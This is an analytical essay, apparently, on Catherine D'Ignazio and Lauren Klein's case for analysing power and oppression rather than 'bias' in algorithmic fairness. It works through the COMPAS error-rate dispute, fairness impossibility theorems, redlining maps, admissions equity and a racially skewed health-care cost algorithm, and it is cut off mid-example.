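# Catherine D'Ignazio's case for moving from "bias" to "power" in algorithmic fairness

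## What fairness researchers mean by "bias"

When an algorithm harms people, researchers and journalists usually call the fault "bias". Catherine D'Ignazio, a professor of urban science and planning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who directs its Data + Feminism Lab, objects to the word because she thinks it locates the fault in a dataset, a model or a person and leaves out the social inequality behind all of them. She would rather talk about power, meaning roughly who gains and who loses from the way institutions work. She and Lauren Klein of Emory University first made this case in *Data Feminism* (2020). D'Ignazio summed it up in the title of a 2022 essay, "The Urgency of Moving From Bias to Power", and she and Klein extended it from data science to AI in "Data Feminism for AI" (2024).

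Whether the objection is a good one depends on what people mean by "bias", and they mean at least four different things.

In everyday speech, bias means a person's prejudice. *Collect, Analyze, Imagine, Teach*, the second chapter of D'Ignazio and Klein's book, borrows an example from the writer Virginia Eubanks. New York built a computerised Welfare Management System in the early 1970s on the assumption that discrimination comes from prejudiced individuals, such as a caseworker who turns away families she dislikes. Removing caseworkers was supposed to solve the problem, so automated rules replaced many of them.

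A dataset that represents some people badly can be biased even if nobody was prejudiced. In an interview with the Green European Journal, D'Ignazio gives the example of collections of face photographs that consist mostly of white men. Software trained on them tends to do worse on everyone else.

Statisticians use the word more narrowly, calling an estimate biased if it consistently misses in the same direction. The risk score discussed in most of this section has this kind of error. Among people labeled "high risk", 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of the women did. A judge who reads the label the same way for both will consistently overestimate how likely the women are to reoffend.

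Finally, "bias" can mean a difference between groups in a system's results. For example, a tool might wrongly mark harmless people as dangerous more often in one group than in another. Fairness research, the mainly technical field that defines and tries to reduce such differences, usually measures this kind of bias. The measurement doesn't show what caused the gap, which may come from a prejudiced designer or a lopsided dataset but can also appear without either. The best-known case in the field is largely a dispute about how to interpret such a gap.

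### The COMPAS audit

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product from Northpointe, now called Equivant, that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. According to *Machine Bias*, the 2016 ProPublica investigation that made the tool notorious, the scores are based on 137 questions, some answered by defendants and the rest filled in from criminal records. The form asks whether a parent ever went to jail, how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs and how often the defendant got into fights at school. It does not ask about race, but D'Ignazio and Klein argue that some of the questions stand in for it. One is about growing up with a single mother, and they cite figures showing that 67% of Black children in the United States live in single-parent households, compared with 25% of white children.

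A high score can add months to a person's sentence. Paul Zilly, a Wisconsin man who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, agreed to a plea deal in which the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail. The judge looked at his COMPAS scores, threw out the deal and gave him two years in state prison. After an appeal, the judge cut this to 18 months, the sentence he said he would probably have given without the scores.

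Northpointe kept its calculations secret, so ProPublica's reporters could not inspect the formula and instead judged the tool by its results. D'Ignazio praises this approach in Tufts Now's *Data Is What We Make of It* (2022). The reporters used a public records request to get two years of scores from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida. Officials there mainly use COMPAS to decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. The reporters compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants with what happened afterwards.

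ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some other minor violations. It counts a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a flag. The error counts cover the 7,214 people for whom ProPublica had two years of follow-up. The table gives these counts for Black and white defendants, along with the rates calculated from them.

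| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rearrest rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's headline finding was that the tool's false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest whom it had wrongly flagged, was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had scored as low risk, was higher for white defendants. So the errors tended to make Black defendants look more dangerous than they turned out to be, and white defendants less dangerous. The pattern also held when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above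 as flags, with false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

Northpointe rejected the analysis. It argued that the scores had similar predictive value for both groups, meaning that a flagged defendant was about as likely to be arrested again whether Black or white. ProPublica's own counts support this: 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants were arrested again, a small difference that runs against white defendants.

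Both sides were describing the same mistakes. The tool wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants. ProPublica divided that number by the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest and got 45%. Dividing it by the 2,174 Black defendants who were flagged gives 37%, and the same calculation for white defendants gives 41%. ProPublica's rate measures how likely the tool is to flag someone who will stay out of trouble, which a defendant might want to know, while a judge might want to know how often a flag is wrong, which is the second rate. Both rates seem too important to ignore.

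The rearrest rates in the table are best read as approximate. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found an important mistake in the two-year datasets that ProPublica built and many later fairness papers reused.

D'Ignazio and Klein rely heavily on this audit. They write that the reporters "were able to prove systemic racial bias", and D'Ignazio, in *5 questions on data and accountability with Julia Angwin*, calls the story an "undeniable, real world example" of harm. The main text of their chapter in *Data Feminism* describes the error rates in words and mentions the company's claim that it does not consider race, but leaves out the company's reply about predictive value. The endnotes cite ProPublica's articles but not that reply. Someone who knew the case only from the book would not learn that the two groups' results are nearly equal on another reasonable measure.

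### Why both sides could be right

Even a better tool usually could not satisfy both ProPublica and Northpointe, and a small invented example shows why.

Suppose that over the next two years the police rearrest 500 of the 1,000 defendants in one group and 300 of the 1,000 in another. Suppose also that the tool flagged 60% of the rearrested people in each group, which makes 300 correct flags in the first and 180 in the second. If a flag has the same predictive value in both groups, so that 60% of flagged people are rearrested, the tool must have flagged 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second. Of those flags, 200 were wrong in the first group and 120 in the second. The first group has more wrong flags but fewer people who were not rearrested, 500 compared with 700, so its false positive rate is 40%, while the second group's is 17%.

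Any fix creates another disparity. To bring the first group's rate down to 17%, the tool could wrongly flag only about 86 people in that group. If it still caught 60% of the people with a new arrest, a flag would be right 78% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second, and judges would have reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the group. If the predictive value stayed at 60%, the tool could correctly flag only about 129 people in the first group, and would miss 74% of those with a new arrest, compared with 40% in the second.

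With letters in place of the numbers, the same steps give a formula. Let p be the share of a group whom the police rearrest, PPV the predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no wrong flags or no correct ones. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this to show that when rearrest rates differ, a tool with equal predictive value at some cutoff must have unequal false positive rates or unequal false negative rates at that cutoff. The first version of the paper, from October 2016, applied this to Broward County, where the rearrest rates were 51% and 39% and scores meant about the same for both groups. Some imbalance in the error rates was therefore unavoidable.

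Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores that are probabilities instead of yes-or-no flags. They set three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that about 70% of the people in each group who score 70% are rearrested. The average score of people who are not rearrested should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who are. A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal rearrest rates. Even nearly meeting them requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates. The theorem covers any way of assigning the scores, including a judge's own estimates.

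Kleinberg and his co-authors point out that, outside those special cases, a critic can always find some natural measure on which a set of risk scores looks biased. Anyone who uses "bias" as an accusation therefore has to show a gap and also explain why it matters more than the gap that would replace it if it were closed.

The theorem does not justify whatever gap a tool has, though. COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest and only 52% of the white ones. Had it flagged 52% of both, with the predictive value for Black defendants still at 63%, their false positive rate would have been about 33% instead of 45%, but the tool would have missed more people who did have a new arrest. A court has to choose between such outcomes, and arithmetic can't determine which it should accept.

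All of these calculations also take the rearrest rates as given. Surya Mattu, one of the ProPublica reporters, objected to this in a comment that D'Ignazio and Klein quote, saying that the police are more likely to arrest African Americans "regardless of whether they committed a crime or not". Suppose that 500 people in each of the two invented groups commit a new offence, but the police arrest all 500 in the first group and only 300 in the second. Every number in the example stays the same, including the tool's predictive value and the false positive rates of 40% and 17%, but 200 offenders in the second group are recorded as not having reoffended. The numbers would also be the same if the first group really did offend more, for reasons that might themselves have a long history. Because the fairness measures are identical in both situations, they can't show why 51% of one group and 39% of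 the other had a new arrest, or how well arrests measure offending.

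## What D'Ignazio means by "power"

In *Data Feminism*, D'Ignazio and Klein define power as the current arrangement of structural privilege and structural oppression among social groups. Some groups enjoy unearned advantages because people like them designed society's systems, and the systems work for people like them. Other groups face systematic disadvantages because the designers neither came from those groups nor had them in mind. D'Ignazio and Klein want the word "power" to cover things like a gap in rearrest rates that no fairness measure can explain.

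Power in the book's sense is a relation between groups, whereas in everyday speech a minister or a boss has power if other people have to do what she decides. The same person can be in the dominant group in one relation and the subordinate group in another. D'Ignazio and Klein, for example, describe themselves as two straight white women who have experienced sexism but cannot speak from experience about racism. A group's size doesn't determine whether it is dominant. They call women "minoritized", meaning that a dominant group devalues them, even though women are about half of humanity.

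Power can cause harm without anyone intending it. Until recently, engineers treated a man's body as the normal one and gave crash-test dummies the size and shape of men, which the book links to a 47% higher chance of injury for women.

The word "because" in the definition is a causal claim, though, and needs checking in each case. A group can do badly under a system for reasons other than who designed it. The dummies are an easy case because the omission is visible in the equipment. Rearrest rates are harder because they reflect policing, poverty and actual offending, and nobody designed the combined result.

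### The matrix of domination

D'Ignazio and Klein describe how such arrangements work using a model that the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins set out in *Black Feminist Thought* (1990). Her "matrix of domination" has four domains, and sexism, racism, class and other systems of power interlock in each. D'Ignazio and Klein illustrate the domains with the history of voting in the United States and with Mexico's poor records on femicide, the gender-related killing of women and girls.

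| Domain | What it covers | Voting in the United States | Femicide data in Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Laws, policies and the institutions behind them | The Fourteenth Amendment (1868) refers to voters as "male citizens" | The law recognises femicide, but no specific policy ensures that agencies collect adequate data |
| Disciplinary | The bureaucracy that administers the rules | Literacy tests, photo ID rules, purges of voter rolls | Officials pass on responsibility and fail to investigate |
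| Hegemonic | Culture, media and ideas | A 1910s pamphlet told women they needed no ballot to clean a sink | After the killing of a student in 2017, prosecutors called her an alcoholic on social media |
| Interpersonal | What individuals live through | A voter loses half a day's pay waiting in line | Men kill women, both cis and trans |

Fairness research cannot measure the Mexican case, because nobody has collected a dataset whose error rate could be calculated. María Salguero, who works alone and unpaid, has tried to fill the gap by mapping more than 5,000 femicides since 2016 from press reports and tips.

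The matrix can also change what people count as a solution. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that face-detection software detected a white mask but not her dark-skinned face. She and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru later showed that commercial systems were up to 44 times more likely to misclassify darker-skinned women than lighter-skinned men. Training on more dark-skinned faces, the obvious remedy, could shrink this gap and still leave people worse off. CloudWalk, a Chinese company that also supplies the police in China, made a deal to get such faces from the government of Zimbabwe in return for a national face database and surveillance equipment. That could harm Zimbabweans, since their government has a dismal human rights record. D'Ignazio and Klein place Buolamwini and Gebru's audit in the disciplinary domain only. Buolamwini's call for a moratorium on police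 use of the technology belongs to the structural domain, and her poems and talks belong to the hegemonic domain.

This is useful as a checklist, but it doesn't help decide which domain to work on first. Mexico set up a special commission, lost a case in an international court and passed a law on femicide, but the book reports that deaths in Ciudad Juárez kept rising.

### The privilege hazard

D'Ignazio and Klein use the term "privilege hazard" to explain why capable designers miss harms they don't intend. They argue that people with good educations, credentials and social standing are badly placed to recognise oppression because they rarely run into it. A man who gets every loan he applies for has little reason to wonder how lenders treat other people. The problem grows when his teammates are like him. According to the book, no coder, tester or user of the face-detection software had noticed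 its failure, or thought to look for it, before Buolamwini did.

This is plausible as an account of what people pay attention to. But the book supports it with cases, which can't show how much more often a mixed team catches such faults. D'Ignazio and Klein also go further than they need to when they write that it would be "a profound surprise" if a field dominated by elite white men could spot bias before releasing a product. Taken that far, the idea becomes hard to dispute, because any privileged person who doubts that a system is oppressive seems to confirm it. Audits avoid this problem because people who have never had Buolamwini's experience can still check her numbers.

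The book itself may be the best evidence for the privilege hazard, which evidently affects even people who have named it and are trying to avoid it. D'Ignazio and Klein set targets for whose work they would cite and had an assistant count the results. References to people and projects in the Global South rose from 20 in the draft to 41 in the final version, but those in the Global North rose from 278 to 933, so the southern share fell from about 7% to 4%. D'Ignazio and Klein explain that when they needed a scholarly reference, they turned to work they already knew, and they compare this to the privilege hazard.

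The count also supports the objection that their framework centres on the United States. Collins developed the matrix from the experience of Black American women, and the book usually treats white people as the dominant race. Someone studying caste in India could keep the four domains but would have to redefine the groups. In their 2024 paper, Klein and D'Ignazio concede that theirs "are not the only models of structural power that exist" and that other scholars start from capitalism or colonialism. D'Ignazio has since drawn examples from Latin America. The announcement of one of her talks, Furman University's *Catherine D'Ignazio CLP*, credits data activists, mostly from that region, with leading the way in an ethics that takes power into account.

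### Two maps of Detroit

*Collect, Analyze, Imagine, Teach* opens with two maps that make a good test of whether "power" picks out anything that "bias" misses.

The Detroit Board of Commerce, whose members were all white men, produced the first map, *Residential Security Map*, with the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1939. It shades in red the areas where lending was supposedly risky. In the practice now known as redlining, the ratings reflected residents' race and ethnicity instead of each applicant's ability to repay, and every Black neighbourhood in the city fell in a red area.

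The second map, from 1971, is titled *Where Commuters Run Over Black Children on the Pointes-Downtown Track*. Gwendolyn Warren, a local organiser, led the group of Black young adults who made it, and white academic geographers taught them mapping techniques. Nobody had published records of the deaths, so Warren cultivated political contacts who could get the details from the police. Black dots show where the children died. At one street corner, white drivers had killed six children in six months.

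Both maps view the city from above and use keys and shading in ordinary ways. "Bias" can say a good deal about the 1939 one, since a comparison of equally creditworthy Black and white applicants would have exposed it at once. But suppose the board had ignored race, rated each area by how often borrowers there failed to repay, and got every rate right. Housing discrimination was older than the map, so many Black neighbourhoods might have come out red anyway. Without loans, their residents could not have built up wealth by owning homes, and their poverty would have made the next map look accurate too. An audit that counted errors would have found little wrong. (The chapter makes a similar complaint about risk scores like COMPAS, which also judge individuals using data from an unequal past.)

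The 1971 map might do worse in a test for bias. It deliberately plots only Black children, so it can't show by itself whether white children died less often, and its makers had a stake in the result. Yet the 1939 map is plainly more objectionable. It helped lenders refuse people loans and protected the property of families like its makers' own, while Warren's group wanted to prove to people in authority that the deaths had a structural cause.

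D'Ignazio and Klein insist that the makers' identities matter too. Comparing the maps is less helpful here, because they differ in makers, purpose and effect all at once. A redlining map by Black bankers would have done the same damage, and if the Board of Commerce had mapped the deaths and then made the road safe, few parents would have cared who drew the map. But the makers' position does help explain why the board mapped lending risk and Warren's group mapped children's deaths. It affects which questions people ask, a difference that no measurement of error would detect.

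### From social groups to companies

Klein and D'Ignazio repeat their definition of power in the 2024 paper and then broaden it. The book had concentrated on who was missing from data science. By 2024, they write, corporations had achieved a near-total "capture" of AI research, so examining power also has to mean examining money. Companies choose which questions to study and which models to train, and leave other people to bear harms such as pollution and surveillance. Klein and D'Ignazio trace this to what the political theorist Cedric Robinson called racial capitalism, in which markets depend on social hierarchies that let some groups accumulate wealth and leave others open to exploitation. They mostly cite this tradition rather than defend it, and readers who think competition can also reduce discrimination will want more argument.

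Their account of colonial labour is more concrete. Companies in rich countries send low-paid and sometimes traumatic data work abroad, for instance to the workers in Kenya who screened offensive material for ChatGPT. The paper cites earlier research by Julian Posada, whose later *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (2026) draws on interviews with 38 data workers, web traffic and the instructions workers receive. Most of the workers he encountered were in Venezuela. He argues that generative AI depends on existing inequalities within and between countries. The interviews are direct evidence of how the work is organised for some workers, but they can't establish how common such conditions are across the industry.

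Corporate control doesn't fit the original definition very well. A company whose staff perfectly mirrored the world's population could still own the data centres and decide alone what to build. Such control looks like a second kind of power, which overlaps with the privilege of social groups but would remain if that privilege disappeared.

Tenant screening shows why the second kind matters. Screening companies use eviction records, arrest records and credit scores to predict whether an applicant will pay the rent. Klein and D'Ignazio object that the records are poor and reflect racial inequality in American housing. This is a complaint about bias, and better data might partly answer it. Their other complaint is that the landlord knows almost everything about the tenant, while the tenant cannot find out whether the landlord evicts people unfairly or neglects repairs. An error-free score would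 not fix that imbalance and, if anything, would make it worse.

A landlord might reply that tenants start out knowing more about their own finances, and that screening only corrects that imbalance. That seems fair with respect to the rent, but by the same reasoning tenants should be able to see the landlord's record. An audit of the screening tool would never lead anyone to ask for that record.

The paper also calls AI models "status quo machines" because, it argues, they learn from records of an unequal past and favour outputs from the middle of the probability distribution over unusual ones. In a conversation reported in Data-Pop Alliance's *Data Feminism in the AI Era*, D'Ignazio similarly predicted that generative AI would probably worsen existing inequalities. The "status quo" description is reasonable as a 2024 claim about social patterns, and the paper cites studies that found bias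 against women, Muslims and ethnic minorities in language models. It does not hold for novelty in general, since AI had proved major open conjectures in mathematics by late 2026. A model capable of such proofs can still repeat social stereotypes, such as describing nurses as women.

### Who gets to warn about AI

Klein and D'Ignazio apply the same analysis to debates about AI risk in their 2024 paper. They contrast people in positions of power, who "sound the alarm on future hypothetical harm" such as robots developing nuclear weapons, with researchers, many of them women, queer people or people of colour, who point to harm that AI is doing now. They also mention the skewed gender balance among signers of the "AI pause" letter, a 2023 appeal to temporarily stop training the most powerful models.

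AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced systems from causing large-scale harm, could answer that a warning is no less likely to be true because powerful men give it. They could also object to the reference to robots, since alignment is about whether an AI system pursues the aims its developers intended, and that question arises for existing systems too. The two sides don't have to be rivals, because both would see a problem if only a few companies controlled extremely capable AI.

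Klein and D'Ignazio make a stronger case about whose warnings are taken seriously. By their account, research teams led by Black women were the first to document misogyny, racism and pornography in LAION, a collection of images and text for training AI, but LAION's creators took note only when white researchers at Stanford replicated the work. That is a reason to listen to different people, though it has no bearing on how likely the future harms are.

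### Power by design and power by consent

In her recent talks, D'Ignazio has focused more on who controls AI. At Harvard's Radcliffe Institute, she asked an audience, "Who here had any democratic input into ChatGPT?", according to Harvard Magazine's *Taking the Fight for Equality into the AI Era* (2025). At an MIT luncheon on 26 February 2026, she offered a working definition of "technofascism", in which big tech companies, the culture around them and billionaires on the right all collude with authoritarian politics, according to The Tech's *Women's and Gender Studies researchers work to hold AI accountable*. Her lab is running an online course on technofascism until May 2027, and MIT Press has announced her book about resisting it.

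Collusion is deliberate, whereas power as defined in 2020 did not require intent. This matters because teaching designers about oppression may help with oversights but won't stop an official who wants to track protesters. Cindy Cohn, the executive director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told The Tech that technology does play a part in how the US government exercises power, but warned that focusing on it could blind people to "plain, old-fashioned authoritarianism".

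At a Stanford panel on 14 May 2026, D'Ignazio said that feminism "addresses unevenly distributed power" and that feminist AI is impossible under the current political economy (Clayman Institute, *Gender, Power, and AI*). According to flotisserie's blog account of the panel, *Gender, Power and AI* (2026), her reasons were the ownership of the technology and the emphasis on profit. She prefers small models that their users help to design, such as her lab's tool for finding news reports of feminicide.

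Under the 2020 definition, power consists of unearned privilege and oppression, which would not be worth distributing more evenly. Taken literally, that definition makes a new injustice of the "tenant power" that Klein and D'Ignazio want to build in their 2024 paper, and of the legal power they want governments to use against companies. In these passages they clearly mean an ability to act, but they never say what makes that ability legitimate. D'Ignazio's question about ChatGPT suggests that democratic consent does. Consent can't be sufficient, because elected legislators put "male citizens" into the Fourteenth Amendment. Klein and D'Ignazio add that designers should pay particular attention to the people a system affects most.

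Those people may want different things. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a model to predict which children are at risk of abuse. The model draws on records from public services, which poor parents use more than rich ones, so it singles out poor families, as Eubanks showed. D'Ignazio and Klein conclude that the model meets the county's goals and not those of "the children and families" it is supposed to serve. But a child in danger at home needs the county to have and use power over the parents.

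## The argument for replacing "bias" with "oppression"

In *Collect, Analyze, Imagine, Teach*, D'Ignazio and Klein turn their account of power into advice for people who work with data. They use "data ethics" for the growing field that responds to harmful algorithms by talking about bias, fairness, accountability and transparency. They favor "data justice", which starts from historical inequality and aims to dismantle it. A table in the chapter pairs six terms from data ethics with their preferred replacements.

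| Concepts that secure power | Concepts that challenge power |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Co-liberation |
| Bias | Oppression |
| Ethics | Justice |
| Fairness | Equity |
| Transparency | Reflexivity |
| Understanding how algorithms work | Understanding the history, culture and context behind them |

D'Ignazio and Klein use "oppression" in the same structural sense as in their definition of power. For them, equity means taking past and present differences in power into account when distributing things. Reflexivity means examining one's own position in the matrix of domination and taking responsibility for it. They see signs of it among Google employees who objected to Project Maven, a Defense Department programme that used AI to make drone strikes more accurate.

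Co-liberation aims to free both dominant and oppressed groups from an oppressive system through work that benefits both. The chapter's main example is Our Data Bodies, a project led by five women that works with community organisations in three US cities. The team had planned a general study of data profiling but switched to surveillance because residents raised that problem. D'Ignazio and Klein would judge such a project partly by how much trust it builds and how far institutions share their power. They say these "squishy" qualities are entirely measurable but don't show how to measure them.

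Some of the preferred terms can't replace the terms they are paired with. A defendant who wants to challenge a COMPAS score needs to see the formula and to have someone who must answer for mistakes. Northpointe's staff could have thought hard about their own privilege and still kept the formula secret. D'Ignazio evidently still wants accountability, since she told Mackereth and Drage, hosts of the Good Robot podcast, that people in power need pressure to make them accountable to more communities.

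### From "imagined objectivity" to "secure power"

The first column had a different heading in the draft of *Data Feminism* that D'Ignazio and Klein put online for comment in November 2018. The website Data Smart Schools copied the draft's version of the table. The six pairs were the same, but the first column listed concepts that "uphold 'imagined objectivity'" and the second listed concepts that "strengthen real objectivity".

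The sociologist Ruha Benjamin uses the term "imagined objectivity" for the false belief that datasets and algorithms are less partial than people. The term describes designers who expected automated welfare rules to end discrimination. It applies less well to fairness researchers, because anyone who audits an algorithm for bias already doubts that it is objective, though they might still imagine that fixing it will make it so.

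The claim that a concept secures power is about its effects. A researcher with no illusions about data could still help to preserve an unjust arrangement, for example by patching a system that should have been scrapped. Testing the claim would require comparing what happens to inequality where organisations adopt fairness measures and where they don't, and D'Ignazio and Klein offer no such comparison. They also give the same reason under both headings, which is that these concepts locate the source of the problem in individuals or technical systems. That could show that a diagnosis is mistaken, but it isn't enough to show that the mistake keeps anyone in power.

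### The argument and its premises

The case for the second column comes down to four claims:

1. Data ethics treats the harm that algorithms do mainly as bias.
2. Calling a harm "bias" places its cause in flawed individuals or flawed technical systems.
3. Harms that keep recurring come from structural oppression.
4. Remedies that ignore this cause narrow the possible responses and keep existing power in place.

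D'Ignazio and Klein conclude that data work should start from the assumption that oppression is the problem. They expect this to change what people work on and with whom, and to make people more willing to say that data and technology should not be used at all.

Even if all four claims are true, they only show that data workers should not ignore oppression. A doctor who knows that damp housing gave her patient asthma still has to measure his breathing, and she may be able to treat him long before anyone repairs the building.

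The claim about data ethics was a reasonable description of the main trend in 2020, but D'Ignazio told the physicist Sean Carroll that it did not cover all the work in the field (Carroll, *Catherine D'Ignazio on Data, Objectivity, and Bias*). In its endnotes, *Data Feminism* also praises feminist work on an "ethics of care", which emphasises relationships and shared responsibilities. The endnotes also give a practical reason for worrying about the label. Funders were putting large sums into "ethics", including a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, and the choice of word could affect which projects got the money.

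It is less clear that the word "bias" places the cause in individuals or technical systems. The designers of New York's welfare system did think of discrimination as personal prejudice, and chose their remedy accordingly. But in "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had already distinguished bias that arises from technical choices from "preexisting" bias, which comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes. D'Ignazio and Klein quote a later piece by Julia Powles and Nissenbaum that calls bias real but "a captivating diversion". Nissenbaum evidently thought that people could lose sight of the social causes, but her taxonomy with Friedman shows that they can use the word without doing so.

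Costanza-Chock, the design scholar whose idea of equity D'Ignazio and Klein adopt, uses the vocabularies of bias and oppression together. *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination* describes Costanza-Chock's experience of going through an airport body scanner as a nonbinary trans person. The operator must press a button for "male" or "female", and the machine flags Costanza-Chock's body as anomalous either way. Costanza-Chock calls this system "biased against us", explains it with Collins's matrix of domination, and asks for more bias audits, provided they examine combinations such as race and gender together.

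D'Ignazio and Klein name the root cause, "the matrix of domination", three times in a row. Their evidence is a series of cases they call "connected data points". For instance, face-analysis software failed to detect Buolamwini, and in 1995 nobody invited the women who had worked on ENIAC, an early computer, to its fiftieth anniversary celebration. Sexism is a plausible common factor in these cases, but a list of examples that fit can't show that every recurring harm has the same origin.

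The inflated COMPAS scores for women fit the argument badly. A scale fitted mostly to a group that reoffends more will tend to overstate the risk of any group that reoffends less, including a dominant one. The scale may have gone uncorrected because its designers took men as the norm, as designers did with crash-test dummies. The matrix of domination would then explain why the error lasted, but the error would still have arisen from the difference in reoffending.

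D'Ignazio has defended making claims this broad. In an interview with Cole, Fritzell and colleagues (*2024 Collaborative Book Review*, 2024), she called *Data Feminism* "a very rhetorical book" whose claims are often strong and expansive. She said that narrow studies are necessary, but that people who do nothing else will spend all their time proving that inequality exists and never act. That is a good reason not to demand fresh proof of racism before every project, but it doesn't show what caused a particular harm, and the choice of remedy often depends on the cause.

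Klein added that she and D'Ignazio sometimes reached a strong conclusion before finding a citation for it. When they checked their impression that few women were at the top of technology companies, they found that the leading companies had no female chief executives. The evidence supported them in that case, but people who look for support are less likely to come across objections. This may be why their account of COMPAS omits Northpointe's reply about predictive value.

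### Does work on bias keep power in place?

D'Ignazio and Klein make two criticisms of the concepts in the table's first column, one much milder than the other. In the table's heading, they describe these concepts as securing power, and in the text they add that this happens even when nobody intends it, because the concepts let the matrix of domination "off the hook". On the same page, they write that the concepts may do good work and are only "inadequate on their own". A reviewer in American Scientist (2021) took the milder criticism to be their real view, and wrote that D'Ignazio and Klein weren't trying to shame anyone.

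The milder charge is easy to accept, since no fairness measure can explain a gap in rearrest rates. The stronger charge needs a mechanism, and the most likely one is distraction. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences* cites the argument that focusing on removing bias from datasets and algorithms probably distracts from other, possibly more important harms. This could easily happen in a company with one small ethics team that has already decided to launch its product.

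But the best-known audit of bias helped people to reject a whole kind of tool, which is the response that talk of bias is supposed to rule out. D'Ignazio and Klein report that this audit, the COMPAS story, prompted a New York City council member to propose a bill on algorithmic accountability, which became law in 2018 and created a task force. According to an endnote, it also led more than a hundred civil rights groups to sign a statement against using risk-assessment algorithms before trial. Amazon's hiring software is a similar case. D'Ignazio told the Green European Journal that the company trained it on the résumés of its mostly male employees, found that it marked down graduates of women's colleges, and abandoned it after failing to remove the bias.

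In the chapter, D'Ignazio and Klein praise the COMPAS audit, but a few pages later they ask why anyone should settle for auditing systems afterwards if they could design for co-liberation from the start. Their own account of the privilege hazard suggests one answer. If well-meaning designers routinely miss harms they have never experienced, some who design for co-liberation will miss them too, and someone will have to check the results. D'Ignazio took a more moderate position in the Good Robot interview, saying that audits have a place and objecting only to treating them as "the answer".

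### Equality from t = 0

Replacing fairness with equity changes where people look for causes, and it also changes the rule for distributing resources and punishments. D'Ignazio and Klein describe equality as a rule that starts from the present, t = 0, and distributes them according to how things stand now. They argue that under this rule, people who are ahead will stay ahead and people who start behind can never catch up.

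Whether that is true depends on what people receive equally. Suppose one family has $100,000 and another has $20,000, and both earn the same return until their money doubles. The gap between them grows from $80,000 to $160,000. If the government instead gives each family $80,000, the gap stays at $80,000, but the poorer family goes from having a fifth of the other's wealth to more than half.

In her conversation with Carroll, D'Ignazio applied the idea to lending. An engineer can adjust a credit algorithm until its racial gap disappears, but the adjustment doesn't explain why lenders came to see Black borrowers as risky. She wants the past 200 years to be "part of the model".

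In a 2018 keynote, Costanza-Chock suggested what that might mean for university admissions. A university would decide whom to admit partly by looking at whom it had kept out in the past. MIT excluded women for decades, so a fair entering class there might now be 90% women and people of colour. D'Ignazio and Klein endorse the approach but don't explain where the 90% comes from. White men make up roughly 30% of the US population, so a class that mirrored the country would already be about 70% women and people of colour. In Costanza-Chock's example, white men's share would fall from that 30% to about 10%.

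American universities could not lawfully select students by race to reach that figure today. In 2023, three years after the book came out, the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The ruling also applies to private universities that take federal money, because, as *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* explains, the Court holds them to the same constitutional standard through civil rights law. The article also discusses policies that don't mention race, such as favoring applicants who come from poor families or descend from enslaved people. Some of these policies take history into account too, so the ruling may leave room for a weaker form of equity.

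A fixed share also raises the problem of quotas. The Thurgood Marshall Institute's *An Evidence-Based Analysis and Possibilities for Equity* defines quotas as limits on admitting particular groups and reports that universities imposed them on Jewish students until the mid-1900s. A 10% ceiling on white men would have a very different purpose, but it would still turn people away because of their group.

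The moral objection would remain even if the law changed. The places would not go to the women MIT refused, and the young men who lost out would have had no part in refusing them. A defender can reply that MIT is still the same institution and can owe a debt, and that white applicants often benefit from old injustices they didn't commit. This reply works better for race than for sex. Families pass on wealth, so a Black applicant may be poorer today because a bank refused her grandparents a mortgage. But a woman who applies to MIT is no more likely than her brother to have a grandmother MIT turned away. If she deserves a preference, it has to be because of obstacles women face now.

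Rejected applicants might also say that they had earned their places. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) gives some reason to doubt this, at least where an algorithm does the ranking. It compared models that followed the same policy but learned from different random samples of one dataset. At most 9% of applicants were consistently in the top 20%, whereas a perfectly stable ranking would have put the same 20% there every time. Removing race from the data made the outcome more arbitrary for most applicants. So a place near the cutoff is partly luck, but that supports a lottery among good applicants at least as well as it supports a 90% target.

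### The health-care algorithm

The word "equity" covers two ideas here, and a well-known study of American health care helps to separate them. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that hospitals use to choose patients for extra help. Tools of this type are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year, according to an industry estimate. At any given risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients.

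The tool predicted how much a patient's care would cost and used that as a measure of need. Sicker people tend to cost more, but unequal access to care means the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. Suppose one patient gets all the care she needs and another gets only 60% of the care she needs. If each costs $10,000, the first needed $10,000 of care and the second needed nearly $16,700, yet the tool gives them the same score.

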